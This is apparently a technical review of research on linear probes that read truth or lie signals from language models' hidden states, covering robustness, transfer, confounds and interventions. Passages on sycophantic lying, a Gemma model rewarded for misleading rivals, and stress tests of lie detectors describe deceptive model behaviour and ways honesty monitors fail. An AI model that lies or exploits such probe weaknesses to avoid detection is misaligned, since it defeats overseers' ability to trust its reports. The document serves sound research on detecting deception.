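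Rank correlation avoids the problem of scale, and the translated statements provide some evidence about whether the scores keep their order. Between English and French, the correlation of the probe's scores was 0.90 and 0.92 in the two Falcon 40B models and between 0.65 and 0.79 in the 7-billion-parameter models. Between English and Polish, it ranged from 0.35 to 0.87. The scores also differed across the three languages in a statistical test for every model.

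Even these correlations are hard to interpret, because half of the statements were true and half false. Suppose a probe ranks every true statement above every false one in both languages, but otherwise orders them at random. The correlation would still be 0.75, because the true statements rank high in both languages and the false ones rank low. So a correlation of 0.9 shows that the probe preserved at least some of the order among true statements or among false ones, while a correlation of 0.7 might reflect only the separation of true from false. Computing the correlation separately for true and false statements would show how well the probe preserved the order within each group.

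Xia and colleagues come closest to comparing the levels of both kinds of readout. They asked each question with ten differently worded instructions, such as "Answer the question as short as possible", and measured how much the confidence score varied. They kept only the instructions that led to an equivalent answer (64% to 88% of them, depending on the dataset), so the claim stayed nearly the same, although its wording could differ slightly.

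Three of the paper's ten methods use hidden states in ways that could be mistaken for truth probes, but only two are trained probes. One, based on the work of Azaria and Mitchell, predicts whether an answer is correct from the final layer's hidden state at the answer's last token. The other predicts this from the last token of the question, before the model answers. The third, which the paper calls the Hidden Score, reduces the hidden states to a single number that describes how spread out they are, and uses correctness labels only to convert that number into a confidence score. The Hidden Score barely moved when the instruction changed, but its AUROCs of 0.52 to 0.61 were little better than guessing, so its stability is not evidence in favour of probes.

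The probe at the answer's last token was the least stable of the ten methods on all four datasets. Its scores typically varied by 0.08 to 0.14, compared with 0.05 to 0.07 for P(True). The probe at the end of the question varied by only 0.02 to 0.04, but its score cannot depend on the answer.

As before, a score could move more because its scale is wider. One of the study's output measures is a token score, based on the average log probability of the answer's tokens. Platt scaling reduced this score's typical variation from about 0.05 to 0.01, which makes it look five times as stable, but its AUROC stayed the same on every dataset.

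Dividing this unwanted change by a change that should occur largely corrects for scale. Xia and colleagues also measured a suitable divisor, which is how much more a score differs between answers with different meanings than between answers with the same meaning. The table gives averages over the four datasets.

| | Change with the instruction | Response to a different answer | First divided by second |
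|---|---|---|---|
| Probe at the answer's last token | 0.12 | 0.18 | 0.6 |
| P(True) | 0.06 | 0.23 | 0.3 |
| Token score | 0.05 | 0.18 | 0.3 |
| Token score after Platt scaling | 0.01 | 0.04 | 0.3 |
| Verbal confidence | 0.01 | 0.06 | 0.2 |

The two versions of the token score now look alike, as they should. The probe is still about twice as unsteady as P(True), so scale alone doesn't explain the difference. The last two ratios are rough because the published figures are rounded to two decimal places. Verbal confidence has the lowest ratio, but it wasn't very informative. Its AUROC averaged only about 0.63, compared with 0.76 for the probe and 0.74 for P(True).

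The probe's scores probably vary largely because of where it takes its input. For a question about lenses, Llama 3.3 70B gave the answers "Concave lens" and "Concave", which mean the same thing here. The probe scored the first 0.07 and the second 1.00, and Xia's team suggests that this is because the answers end in different words. Mistral's 123-billion-parameter model, given ten different instructions, produced equivalent answers about the element with the symbol Ti, but the probe's scores ranged from 0.00 to 0.98. P(True) scores on that question also varied widely, from 0.01 to 0.84.

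Marks and Tegmark used the hidden state at the full stop to avoid a similar problem. A probe at that position, or in an earlier layer, might vary less than the one Xia and colleagues tested. To find out, researchers would have to freeze such a probe, score the same paraphrased statements with it and with P(True), and report how much each claim's score changes on a common scale. None of the four studies did this.

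## Do truth probes still work on new wordings, negations and tasks?

A probe's scores should change when researchers negate a claim or move to another subject, but a probe that has found a general truth direction should still score true statements above false ones. Similar probes have done this in some experiments and failed badly in others. Much of the disagreement comes from differences in the models, layers and training statements.

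### Transfer between simple topics

Marks and Tegmark provided some of the best early evidence for a general truth direction. They trained probes on comparisons of numbers, such as "Sixty-one is larger than seventy-four", and tested them on statements about Spanish words, such as "The Spanish word 'fruta' means 'goat'". Probes trained with logistic regression, difference of means and contrast-consistent search were all more than 95% accurate in the LLaMA-2 models with 13 and 70 billion parameters.

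A probe might do well on the Spanish translations by tracking how probable a sentence is, because correct translations are also much more probable text. To test this explanation, Marks and Tegmark trained other probes on nonfactual text that ended in either the most likely next token or the 100th most likely. These probes also did well on the Spanish words, so the translation result alone doesn't show that a probe tracks truth. However, they did worse than chance on some sets in which true statements tend to be less probable, and their average accuracy across all the test sets was poor.

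Model size also mattered. In the 13B model, true and false statements separated in opposite directions for "larger than" and "smaller than", but in the 70B model they separated in the same direction. Marks and Tegmark suggest that less capable models may represent a narrower feature, such as whether two things are closely associated. A probe that tracked association would label both "Beijing is in China" and "Beijing is not in China" as true.

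### Negated statements

Levinstein and Herrmann had already found failures of this kind. They used Azaria and Mitchell's method to train small neural networks as probes on hidden states from a LLaMA model with about 30 billion parameters. The probes were 69% to 97% accurate on affirmative statements about a topic left out of training. They then negated some of the statements about science and companies, turning "The earth orbits the sun" into "The earth doesn't orbit the sun". About half of the negated statements were true.

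| Accuracy | Layer 52 | Layer 56 | Last layer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Science statements | 81% | 82% | 83% |
| Negated, with no negations in training | 37% | 37% | 41% |
| Negated, with negated company statements in training | 60% | 57% | 53% |
| Company statements | 74% | 77% | 72% |
| Negated, with no negations in training | 43% | 46% | 56% |
| Negated, with negated science statements in training | 60% | 63% | 57% |

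When the probes were trained without negated statements, five of the six results were worse than guessing. Adding negated statements about another topic to the training data helped only a little, even though these probes had also trained on the affirmative versions of the test statements. Levinstein and Herrmann concluded that the original probes had probably learned some feature that accompanies truth in affirmative sentences.

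Bürger, Hamprecht and Nadler, in *Truth is Universal* (2024), offered a different explanation. They found that hidden states separate by truth along two directions, a general one and one whose meaning reverses when a statement contains a negation. Leaving out everything unrelated to truth, a simplified version of their account is

h = τ · a · t_G + τ · p · b · t_P

Here τ is 1 for a true statement and −1 for a false one, p is 1 for an affirmative statement and −1 for a negated one, t_G is the general direction and t_P the one that depends on polarity (whether the statement is affirmative or negated). The numbers a and b give the strength of each. If the two directions are perpendicular and have length 1, the hidden states are:

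| | True | False |
|---|---|---|
| Affirmative | (a, b) | (−a, −b) |
| Negated | (a, −b) | (−a, b) |

A difference-of-means probe trained on affirmative statements points along (a, b). Up to a constant factor, it gives a true negated statement a score of a² − b² and a false one b² − a². The probe therefore transfers to negated statements if a is larger than b, performs at chance on them if the two are equal, and misclassifies them all if b is larger. Training on equal numbers of affirmative and negated statements cancels the second entry, leaving the direction (1, 0), which classifies all four groups correctly. Consistent with this, Marks and Tegmark also found that adding negated city statements to the training data improved accuracy mainly on negated statements about Spanish words.

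Bürger and colleagues found the same two-dimensional pattern in Gemma-7B, LLaMA2-13B and LLaMA3-8B. They trained a classifier on simple affirmative and negated statements, and it was about 94% accurate on 52 scenarios that were more realistic and in which LLaMA3-8B-Instruct produced lies. In an earlier version of the test, the classifier reached 95%, compared with 79% for logistic regression and 73% for contrast-consistent search.

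In an online discussion of *Truth is Universal*, a reader asked whether the general direction might be a mixture. If part of it reversed in French, for example, just as t_P reverses under negation, the probe would fail on French text. According to the reply, the experiments could not rule this out, but the direction had worked on new topics, new types of statement and different final punctuation.

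The relative strength of the two directions also changes across layers within a model. *Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs* trained a probe at each layer of Llama-3.1-8B on statements such as "The city of Paris is in France". From layer 4 onwards, the probes separated true from false almost perfectly on new statements of that kind. But on negated statements, probes from layers 4 to 10 had an AUROC near 0, which means they almost always ranked false statements above true ones. Probes from the middle layers worked well on negated statements.

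The two-direction account predicts this reversal. At layer 7, the polarity-dependent direction explained about 0.38 of the variance related to truth and the general direction about 0.10, so b was larger than a. At layer 12, each explained about 0.33, and deeper in the model the general direction dominated. Bürger and colleagues had analysed layer 12, so the two-dimensional pattern may be a stage in the model's processing rather than a fixed property of how it represents truth. Testing only on affirmative statements would not reveal the difference, because probes from layers 7 and 25 can both be nearly perfect on them and still classify negated statements in opposite ways.

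Levinstein and Herrmann tested only three layers, all near the end of a 60-layer model, so probing too early a layer cannot explain their result. The model may instead have lacked a consistent truth direction. *Probing the Geometry of Truth* tested this possibility in eight Llama models by training probes on affirmative statements about six topics and applying them to the negated versions. It counted a transfer as successful if AUROC was above 0.5.

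| Model | Topics with successful transfer |
|---|---|
| Llama-2-7B, base and chat | 0 of 6 |
| Llama-2-13B, base and chat | 4 of 6 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, base and instruction-tuned | 4 of 6 |
| Llama-3.1-70B, base | 5 of 6 |
| Llama-3.1-70B, instruction-tuned | 6 of 6 |

Probes were more successful in more capable models, but the criterion for success is lenient, since a probe with an AUROC of 0.55 passes despite being of little use. The test of Llama-3.1-8B used layer 12, where the general and polarity-dependent directions are about equally strong, so a probe on a later layer might have done better. In the more capable models, neural-network probes like those of Levinstein and Herrmann performed about as well as linear ones, which suggests that the type of probe matters less than the model.

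### Different tasks

A new task can change a statement's subject, its format and the reasoning needed to judge it, while negation changes only one word. Azizian, Kirchhof and colleagues (2025), in *The Geometries of Truth Are Orthogonal Across Tasks*, argue that no single probe direction works across such changes. They trained probes to predict whether a model's own answers were correct on seven datasets: three of factual questions and one each of reading comprehension, biology, simple arithmetic and harder mathematics problems. Their main results come from Qwen 2.5 7B, and the results for Phi 4 Mini and Llama 3.1 8B were similar.

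Probes transferred among the three factual datasets but generally did not transfer between the factual datasets and biology or mathematics. Most pairs of probe directions had a cosine similarity below 0.5, and the main exception was a pair from two factual datasets, with a similarity above 0.7. Probes with more similar directions tended to transfer better (correlation 0.59). Probes trained on six datasets and tested on the seventh had much lower AUROCs than probes trained on the seventh, and a more complex probe with 16 specialized parts did no better.

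*Probing the Geometry of Truth* reports more favourable results. Researchers trained probes on simple affirmative and negated factual statements about several topics, then applied them to Llama-3.1-8B's hidden states for exam and trivia questions paired with answers. The probes separated right answers from wrong ones better than chance. On the exam questions, they generally had higher AUROCs than probes trained on other questions from the same exams.

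The practical gain was smaller. The researchers sampled 20 answers to each trivia question and used the probe, with a cutoff of 0.5, to decide which to accept. The probe accepted 80% of the answers, and 64% of those were correct, compared with 55% of all the answers. These figures imply that it accepted about 93% of the correct answers but also about 65% of the wrong ones. The direction transferred well enough to help, but a cutoff of 0.5 was too low for the new task.

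These two studies don't directly contradict each other, because their probes were trained on different data and predict different things. Azizian's team trained probes to predict whether the model had answered correctly, so a probe could succeed by recognizing questions that are easy for the model, and the signs of an easy question may differ between biology and arithmetic. A probe trained on statements that researchers wrote has less opportunity to use that shortcut.

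Even with statements, similar subject matter doesn't reliably predict whether a probe will transfer. In *Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs*, a probe trained on single sums such as "37 + 15 = 52" had an average AUROC of 0.96 on simple statements about cities. But a probe trained on statements such as "Exactly 2 of the following cities are in France: Paris, Marseille" scored only 0.57 on the same kind of statement with five cities. A probe trained on five-city statements scored 0.82 on them, so the model's hidden states did contain information about whether they were true.

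The paper attributes this failure to the number of intermediate results the model must track. With two cities, the model can check two separate facts, but with five it has to count. Longer lists also make sentences longer, and the experiment did not separate the effects of length and counting. Either way, a model may have learned every fact in a statement and still represent the truth of the whole statement along a different direction.

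### What a failed transfer leaves open

Ying, Ravfogel and colleagues (2026) argue in *The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis* that a model can have both general and specific truth directions. A probe trained on one kind of statement will usually combine them, because both help predict the labels. If the specific part dominates, the probe fails on other kinds of statement even though a general direction exists. For example, the directions (a, b) and (1, 0) both perfectly separate true affirmative statements from false ones, so affirmative training data can't show that only (1, 0) will work on negated statements.

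A low cosine between two probes is weak evidence for the same reason. Suppose that hidden states vary only in their first entry, and that two probes have the weights (1, 5, 0) and (1, 0, 5). Their cosine is 1/26, or about 0.04, yet their scores differ only by a constant across all statements, because weights on entries that never vary just add a constant to each score.

Ying and colleagues therefore use a cosine that takes account of how the hidden states vary:

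cos_Σ(w_A, w_B) = w_A·Σw_B / √[(w_A·Σw_A)(w_B·Σw_B)]

The matrix Σ holds the variances and covariances of the test data's hidden states. In the example above, this cosine is 1. Across pairs of datasets, it explained 98% of the variation in how well probes transferred, compared with 56% for the ordinary cosine. It equals the correlation between the two probes' scores on the test data, which makes the close fit less surprising. If one probe separates the test data almost perfectly, another probe whose scores correlate strongly with the first's must separate them well too. The measure is useful for comparing directions but doesn't explain why some of them agree.

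Their main experiments used Llama-3.3-70B and five types of truth:

- definitional, such as "A triangle has three sides"
- empirical, such as the boiling point of water
- logical, such as a valid chain of implications
- fictional, such as "Frodo carried the One Ring to Mordor"
- ethical, covering behaviour that people generally regard as right or wrong.

A probe trained on any one type transferred well to the other four. The researchers then tested probes on two kinds of lying. For sycophantic lying, they asked the model science and mathematics questions, then asked again after a user who claimed expertise suggested an answer. They counted it as a lie when the model abandoned its original answer for the user's. For expectation-inverted lying, they placed true and false statements after an instruction to pretend to be a dishonest person. They counted the true statements as lies because the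 user now expected falsehoods.

Probes trained on the five types of truth had an AUROC of only about 0.55 on these two datasets, and a probe trained on expectation-inverted lying scored about 0.28 on the types of truth. But a single linear probe trained on all the domains together did about as well on each domain as the best probe trained on one domain. Ying and colleagues take this as proof that a general direction exists and that training on a narrow dataset fails to find it.

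The labels complicate this conclusion, because true statements count as lies in the expectation-inverted data. A probe that followed literal truth perfectly would therefore have an AUROC of 0 on this data. A result near 0.5 means that the instruction to be dishonest removed nearly all of the truth probes' ability to separate true statements from false ones, under either labeling. The labeling also requires the jointly trained probe to score a true statement as honest in one context and dishonest in another. Such a probe may be useful for detecting lies, but its score does not estimate the model's credence in the statement.

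A probe trained jointly on several tasks can also succeed when the tasks share no truth direction. Suppose that the true and false statements of one task lie at (1, 0) and (−1, 0), and those of another at (0, 1) and (0, −1). The direction (1, 1) separates both perfectly, although the tasks' own directions are perpendicular. In Azizian and colleagues' experiments, a probe trained on all seven datasets was only slightly worse than the separate probes, and adding up the separate probes' weights worked about as well. This is what we would expect if the joint probe combined unrelated directions.

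A patchwork would work on the tasks in its training data, but there is no particular reason to expect it to work on a new one. Azizian's test with one dataset left out is therefore more informative than joint training, and its result was evidence against a general direction. More varied training may change the result. Ying's team reports that *On the Universal Truthfulness Hyperplane Inside LLMs*, by Liu, Chen and colleagues, found that accuracy on new data fell by about 25% for probes trained on one dataset, while probes trained on more than 40 datasets transferred robustly to new tasks.

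Ying and colleagues also separated the general directions from the domain-specific ones. They trained a probe on all the domains, removed the direction it found, and repeated this several times. Probes trained on what remained were still accurate on their own domain but close to chance on the others. In Llama-3.1-8B, adding most of the specific directions to the hidden states slightly increased the model's preference for correct answers to factual questions, while adding the general direction slightly reduced it. The general direction may therefore be one that a probe can construct from the hidden states but the model doesn't use when it answers.

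Further training can change these relationships. Probes trained on four of the types of truth had an AUROC of 0.74 on sycophantic lying in the base versions of both the 70B and 8B models, but 0.62 and 0.59 respectively in the chat versions. A probe that passes a test on one version of a model may need retesting after the developer updates the model.

### Style, specialty and exam

When a probe fails on a new dataset, the cause could be the topic, the writing style or how the wrong answers were created. Mishra and colleagues tried to separate these causes using medical questions. They took 500 questions from MedQA, a set based on US medical licensing exams, and paired each with a correct and an incorrect answer. Claude Sonnet 4.5 rewrote every pair in four styles: textbook prose, a patient's plain language, a clinician's abbreviated notes and casual internet writing. The researchers trained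 probes on 400 of the questions in textbook style and tested them on the other 100.

| What changed | Average fall in AUROC |
|---|---|
| Medical specialty | 0.03 |
| Writing style | 0.10 |
| Exam: from MedQA to medical questions in MMLU | 0.12 |
| Exam: from MedQA to MedMCQA | 0.21 |

Across four models with 2 to 8 billion parameters, the probes' AUROC averaged 0.775 on new textbook-style questions, so the change of style removed about a third of their advantage over guessing. In every model, AUROC fell most on clinical notes. On MedMCQA, which comes from Indian medical entrance exams, AUROC was only 0.52 to 0.60.

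Mishra and colleagues then ruled out some explanations for the MedMCQA result. When they rewrote 100 MedMCQA questions to resemble MedQA questions, AUROC barely changed (0.559 instead of 0.561), so question format was not the cause. Specialty and style together had too small an effect to explain the fall. The researchers suspect the cause is how the exam's wrong answers were written, but they inferred this by elimination and did not test it directly.

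The figure for writing style may make the probes look more reliable than they are. For each style, the researchers reported results from the layer that did best on that style's own test questions. Someone using a fixed probe could not choose the layer this way. With other ways of choosing it, the average fall ranged from 0.08 to 0.16. Training on all four styles recovered about 0.06 of AUROC on the three non-textbook styles, so part of the fall came from a lack of variety in the training data.

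The study also found that, in the two larger models, changing the style lowered the AUROC of P(True) by 0.063 and that of the probe by 0.095. The difference is small, but it doesn't support the idea that reading hidden states protects a confidence score from changes in phrasing.

### Using one probe across prompts

A fixed probe seems most reliable when the prompt keeps the same form and the statements are simple. In *Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs*, probes trained on bare statements about cities had directions nearly perpendicular to those of probes trained on statements that followed the question "Is the following correct?" The angle alone would be weak evidence that probes fail to transfer, but AUROC also fell sharply at some layers when researchers moved a probe from one prompt to the other. Probes trained under differently worded instructions had much more similar directions,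 so rewording an instruction may do less harm than adding or removing one.

Researchers can make a probe more likely to work on new wordings and tasks by training it on negated statements, several writing styles and the prompt formats they expect to encounter. They should also choose the layer whose probe transfers best, even if another layer's probe does better on statements like those in the training set.

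Even when a probe still separates right answers from wrong ones, its scores may need recalibration. For one model in the medical study, the best cutoff ranged from 0.04 to 1.00 across the four styles. An answer with a probe score of 0.5 could therefore be accepted in one style and rejected in another, as can happen with a logit margin when its threshold shifts.

Setting a cautious cutoff in advance can mean rejecting many correct answers. Azizian and colleagues used six tasks to choose a cutoff meant to accept no more than 30% of wrong answers on a seventh. A standard method accepted 25% of wrong answers on average, but 47% or more in the worst fifth of cases. A stricter method lowered the average to 9%, but it accepted only 24% of correct answers. Anyone using an existing probe on an unfamiliar kind of prompt therefore needs some labelled examples of that kind to set the cutoff and check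 that the probe still separates true claims from false ones.

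## Do truth probes follow the model's beliefs or features that go with truth?

A probe can separate true claims from false ones on every test and still measure something other than what the model treats as true. The probe is trained to match the labels, so it will use anything in the hidden states that predicts them. If it follows a feature that usually accompanies truth, such as familiar wording, its scores will stay stable only when a rewording preserves that feature.

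### Many features fit the same labels

Levinstein and Herrmann compare the problem to an image classifier that has seen cows only on grass and camels only on sand. It may learn to recognize the background, and then label a cow on sand as a camel. They argue that truth is even harder to isolate, because researchers can train and test a probe only on statements they can label with confidence. Such statements tend to be uncontroversial and easy to check, so a probe might instead find one of these features:

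- true, with no negation in the sentence
- true and easy to verify online
- true and commonly believed
- true, or asserted in textbooks
- accepted by scientists
- believed by some particular person.

A probe that tracked any of these would have done well on their original test sets. Adding negated statements to the data rules out the first. Ruling out all the others would require disputed statements, such as "France is hexagonal", whose labels are uncertain. Labelling errors are also a problem. One dataset includes the statement that humans have five senses, which is not clearly true. A probe that tracks textbook claims could match such labels better than a probe that tracks truth.

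This argument shows that a probe can test well after learning the wrong feature, but not that any particular probe has done so. Jayabahu (2026), in *The Truth Was Never Gone*, built a game that separates two features a probe might track, the true value of a secret and the answer the model is required to give. The system prompt gives the model the secret, which is 0 or 1, and a user who is either an ally or a rival asks for it. The model should tell an ally the truth and a rival the opposite. With allies, the true value and the required answer are always the same, so a probe trained on those trials to predict one is also trained to predict the other. With rivals they always differ, so a probe with an AUROC of 0.1 for the true value has an AUROC of 0.9 for the required answer.

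Jayabahu trained Gemma-2-9B to play the game by rewarding it for misleading rivals. On rival trials, a probe trained only on ally trials had an AUROC of 0.006 for the true value at the final layer, while a probe trained on both kinds of trial had an AUROC of 1.000. So the hidden states still contained the true value, although the first probe's result could have suggested that the model had lost or hidden it. The second probe may just be reading a copy of the value from the prompt, so its success doesn't show what the model believes. It also had about twice as many training examples as the first.

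Another experiment tested 14 system prompts with an untrained player, Llama-3.1-8B. Jayabahu refitted the probe on each prompt's ally trials, and its AUROC on rival trials ranged from 0.080 to 1.000. A single probe, fitted on a reference prompt and then frozen, scored between 0.875 and 1.000. For one prompt, both probes classified new ally trials perfectly, but on the same rival trials the refitted probe scored 0.080 and the frozen probe scored 0.986. Comparing only the refitted probes would suggest that this prompt reversed how the model represents truth, but much of the difference came from refitting.

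*Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors* tested whether existing probes track features other than truth, using data in which truth and the other feature conflict. In the likelihood test, earlier examples in the prompt make the false answer more probable. In the persona test, the model plays a character who privately holds a false belief. In the compliance test, the prompt might ask for 7 + 6 in square brackets. The probe then scores "(13)", which is correct but in the wrong format, and "[11]", which is incorrect but in the right format. The AUROCs below are for Llama 3.3 70B.

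| Training data | Likelihood | Persona's belief | Compliance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain factual statements and their negations | 0.982 | 0.621 | 0.070 |
| The same statements in chat format | 1.000 | 0.791 | 0.105 |
| Chat format, one more topic, and questions with an instruction to answer wrongly | 1.000 | 1.000 | 1.000 |

Likelihood hardly misled the first two probes, but both almost always ranked the compliant wrong answer above the correct one. All eight earlier probes in the study failed at least one test. The third probe scored perfectly, but this is less impressive because its training data deliberately separated truth from likelihood and compliance. According to the paper, other confounding features probably remain.

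### Logical consistency does not single out truth

Burns and colleagues designed contrast-consistent search to train a probe without labels, so that it would not learn from the researchers' own judgements. They reasoned that truth has a logical structure that few other features in a model are likely to share. However, Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2023) proved in *Challenges with unsupervised LLM knowledge discovery* that any yes-or-no property of the questions can satisfy the method's loss function equally well.

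The proof constructs a probe that follows an arbitrary property, such as whether a question has an even number of words. If the number is even, the probe gives the "Yes" text a score of 1 and the "No" text a score of 0. If it is odd, the probe reverses the scores. The two scores always sum to 1 and the smaller is always 0, so both terms of the loss are zero, even though the final score for "Yes" shows only whether the number of words is even. A second theorem shows that any probe can be transformed into one that follows an arbitrary property without changing its loss.

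These theorems prove that such probes exist, but not that training will produce them. Farquhar and colleagues tested what training produces in practice, using film reviews and Chinchilla, a 70-billion-parameter model. Their prompt introduced Alice as an expert whose answers everyone copies. After each review, they added "Alice thinks it is positive" or "Alice thinks it is negative", chosen at random, and then a statement that the review was positive or negative. Contrast-consistent search and two other unsupervised methods predicted Alice's opinion accurately but failed to predict whether the review was positive.

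The probes may not have detected Alice's opinion itself. The researchers point out that a probe could get the same result by detecting whether the last word of the prompt matches the word after "Alice thinks it is". Either way, the most prominent difference between the hidden states was not the one the method was supposed to find. The hidden states still contained the information about the review, since logistic regression with labels worked well in all the experiments.

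A less artificial test compared three prompts for TruthfulQA, a set of questions that invite common misconceptions. Adding an instruction to interpret questions literally, with or without mention of a fictional professor, made the unsupervised probes for Chinchilla more accurate. The effect was less systematic in other models. This sensitivity to the prompt still makes it hard to get a stable reading, because there is no principled way to decide which of several reasonable prompts reveals what the model knows.

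Stricter consistency rules would remove some false candidates for the model's beliefs, such as the number of words in a question, which changes under paraphrase. But they would not remove popular opinion, because people who believe a claim also tend to reject its negation and accept its paraphrases. Farquhar and colleagues expect models to represent the beliefs of many groups and individuals, because this helps predict what those people write, and those beliefs can be as consistent as the model's own.

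### How much can a text classifier do?

A classifier given only the text is a useful baseline. If it does as well as a probe, the probe's success is no evidence that the model has assessed the claim.

Ghosh and colleagues compared probes with a bag-of-words classifier, which ignores word order and gives extra weight to words that occur in few questions. The probes, applied to the last token of the prompt before the model answers, predicted whether ten sampled answers to a question would disagree more than usual, so they measured answer consistency rather than truth. For factual recall, the signal usually first appeared in one of the first two layers. At the layer where it first appeared, the bag-of-words classifier did at least as well as the probe in 9 of 11 combinations of model and question set.

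The probes did better in deeper layers, and at their best layers they beat the text classifier by 0.04 to 0.13 in AUROC. However, the study included a combination only if the probe beat the text classifier at some layer, so every comparison was certain to show a lead. Each comparison also used at most 100 held-out questions. The result casts doubt on the early signal, but it doesn't show that the later layers contain no information beyond the question's wording.

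Text cues can be even more useful when the model has already written an answer. Villuri and colleagues asked models to write the conclusions of logical arguments, then predicted which conclusions were correct from ten visible features, including measures of length, format and completeness. With labels based on keyword matching, these features had an AUROC of 0.870 on new data, compared with 0.856 for probes. When two stronger language models supplied the labels, the features' advantage was larger in the 4-billion-parameter model, at 0.947 to 0.818 under strict grading. The models often failed by writing fragments or half of a conclusion, so errors were easy to detect from the text alone.

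Villuri and colleagues' verification task, in which Qwen3-0.6B always answered YES, removes that advantage because they supply complete conclusions. To find out how much the probe relied on the logic, they trained another probe on hidden states from prompts without the premises.

| AUROC | With premises | Conclusion only |
|---|---|---|
| All conclusions | 0.962 | 0.817 |
| Role swaps | 0.915 | 0.592 |

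Whether a conclusion follows can't be judged without the premises, so a score of 0.817 must come from how the conclusion sounds. Supplying the premises of a different argument gave almost the same result, 0.828. Invalid conclusions were easiest to spot when they contained a negation. In those cases, the conclusion alone gave an AUROC of 0.933.

Role swaps, such as changing "the server notifies the client" to "the client notifies the server", make this shortcut much less useful. Both versions are grammatical and use the same words, so it is hard to judge validity from the conclusion alone. The probe with access to the premises still did well on these swaps, which is good evidence that its score partly reflects a comparison between the premises and the conclusion. There were only 46 role swaps, but the AUROC was 0.897 on a larger group of 73 invalid conclusions made from essentially the same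 words as the valid ones.

Villuri and colleagues also built a task with no plausibility cues. The model reads a list of moves on a grid and a claim about the final position. Every false position is the true endpoint of another list, so the claim alone doesn't show whether it is true, and a probe given only the claim scored 0.500. With the moves included, the probe scored 0.704 on short paths and 0.581 on longer ones. The score seems to have fallen because the model worked out some of the short paths but few of the long ones.

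### What wording and likelihood cannot explain

Most of the true and false factual statements used by Marks and Tegmark are hard to tell apart by their wording alone. In *How High Is 0.6?*, Garg (2026) trained classifiers on short sequences of letters and words from these statements. When tested on statements from the same set, the classifiers were usually close to chance, but they were 97–99% accurate on comparisons of numbers. A probe's success within the number sets is therefore weak evidence that the model represents truth.

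The text classifier has far fewer useful cues when it is trained on one dataset and tested on another. After training on number comparisons, Garg's classifier was 49% accurate on statements about Spanish translations, while the published probes reached 97%. After training on statements about cities and their negations, it was 50% accurate on negated statements about translations, compared with 96–99% for the probes.

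The second result is stronger because a text classifier cannot rule out features that the model computes for itself, such as how likely a sentence is. True negated translations tend to be unlikely text. Marks and Tegmark found a correlation of −0.89 between the truth of these statements and the log probability that LLaMA-2-70B gave them. A probe that favoured likely sentences, or words that belong together, would therefore get most of them wrong. The probes' near-perfect accuracy rules out both shortcuts as the main explanation, at least for simple statements in fairly large models.

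The Spanish translation data do not rule out the possibility that a probe tracks popular belief. People who know Spanish accept the true translations and reject the false ones, so a probe that tracks what people who know the subject accept would give the same labels as one that tracks truth. Separating the two requires claims that many people get wrong.

### When popular belief is wrong

TruthfulQA provides such claims. Its 817 questions have both correct answers and incorrect ones that reflect common misconceptions. *The Confidence Manifold* (Cho, Wu and colleagues, 2026) compared ways of telling the two apart in four models. Semantic entropy, in the table below, measures disagreement among a model's sampled answers.

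| AUROC on TruthfulQA | P(True) | Semantic entropy | Contrast-consistent search | Probe with labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 (124 million parameters) | 0.44 | 0.56 | 0.54 | 0.80 |
| GPT-2 Medium (355 million) | 0.45 | 0.60 | 0.61 | 0.84 |
| Mistral-7B | 0.53 | 0.55 | 0.85 | 0.92 |
| Qwen2-7B | 0.64 | 0.58 | 0.80 | 0.94 |

The output measures have AUROCs of 0.44 to 0.64, and the labelled probes have AUROCs of 0.80 to 0.94. A different threshold for P(True) would not narrow this gap. The gap is specific to misconceptions. On three ordinary question sets, P(True) for Qwen2-7B had an AUROC of 0.93 to 0.95, about the same as a simple probe based on distances to the average correct and incorrect answers.

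One explanation is that the models have learned more about what is true than their outputs show. Training a model to imitate human writing can lead it to repeat a popular myth, but the model may also have learned that the myth is false, since people write about that too. The results for the two 7-billion-parameter models support this explanation. P(True) worked well for Qwen2-7B on ordinary questions, so the model could evidently follow that kind of prompt. In both models, contrast-consistent search separated the answers fairly well, and it can't have done so by fitting the labels because it finds its direction without them. It might, however, have found another prominent difference between myths and corrections.

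The other explanation is that the labelled probe has learned what researchers count as correct, while the model accepts the myths. Levinstein and Herrmann illustrate this possibility with a person who forecasts share prices well by predicting the opposite of what an uncle advises, because the uncle is always wrong. The forecasts depend entirely on the uncle's advice but contradict his beliefs. Similarly, a probe could learn to recognize claims that sound like popular misconceptions and give them low scores, even if the model would endorse every one.

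The GPT-2 result fits this second explanation better. GPT-2 is very small by current standards, and neither its outputs nor contrast-consistent search gave much evidence that it could distinguish the myths from the facts. The labelled probe still reached 0.80, though the model is unlikely to have encoded most of the answers. If a probe can score that well on a model with so little knowledge, a score of 0.94 on a larger model is not by itself good evidence of hidden knowledge.

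Cho and colleagues ruled out some simple cues. A probe based only on answer length had an AUROC of 0.54, while their probe reached 0.926 on paraphrased answers to questions it had not seen in training. Their probe therefore did not depend on exact wording, but it could still have been recognizing common misconceptions, since paraphrasing keeps the misconception intact. Across eight models, probes trained on TruthfulQA alone had average AUROCs of only 0.39 to 0.66 on the ordinary question sets, as we would expect if they mainly recognized misconceptions. Training on several other datasets raised the averages to between 0.73 and 0.91 in the larger, instruction-tuned models.

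A clearer test would be to train a probe only on claims where popular opinion and the facts agree, then apply it to misconceptions. A probe that had learned popular opinion would give higher scores to the myths, while one that had learned the model's verdict would give higher scores to whichever answers the model accepts. High scores for the correct answers would support the view that the probe had learned the model's verdict, because the training labels wouldn't have taught it to reject myths. The averages for jointly trained probes don't settle this, because they come from tests on ordinary questions.

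### Does the model use the direction?

A probe that has only learned to predict the labels might rely on information the model doesn't use to answer. Researchers can test this by changing the model's hidden states along the probe's direction and checking whether its answers change.

Marks and Tegmark shifted LLaMA-2 models' hidden states at the end of a statement along a truth direction. This led the models to judge false statements as true, and shifting the hidden states the other way led them to judge true statements as false. The difference-of-means direction had a larger effect than the one found by logistic regression, although both directions classified statements about equally well.

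*Truth-value judgment in language models* (2024) used the same kind of intervention on pairs of related sentences. Shifting the hidden states of a premise along a truth direction changed the probe's score for a later hypothesis that followed from the premise or contradicted it. This suggests that the model uses the premise's truth information when it processes later claims, although the experiment measured the effect with the same direction, not the model's answers. Here too, logistic regression produced a smaller effect than the difference of means. *Inference-Time Intervention* (2023) likewise concludes that the direction most correlated with truth may not be the one that makes a model's text more truthful, so the most accurate probe is not necessarily the best guide to what the model uses.

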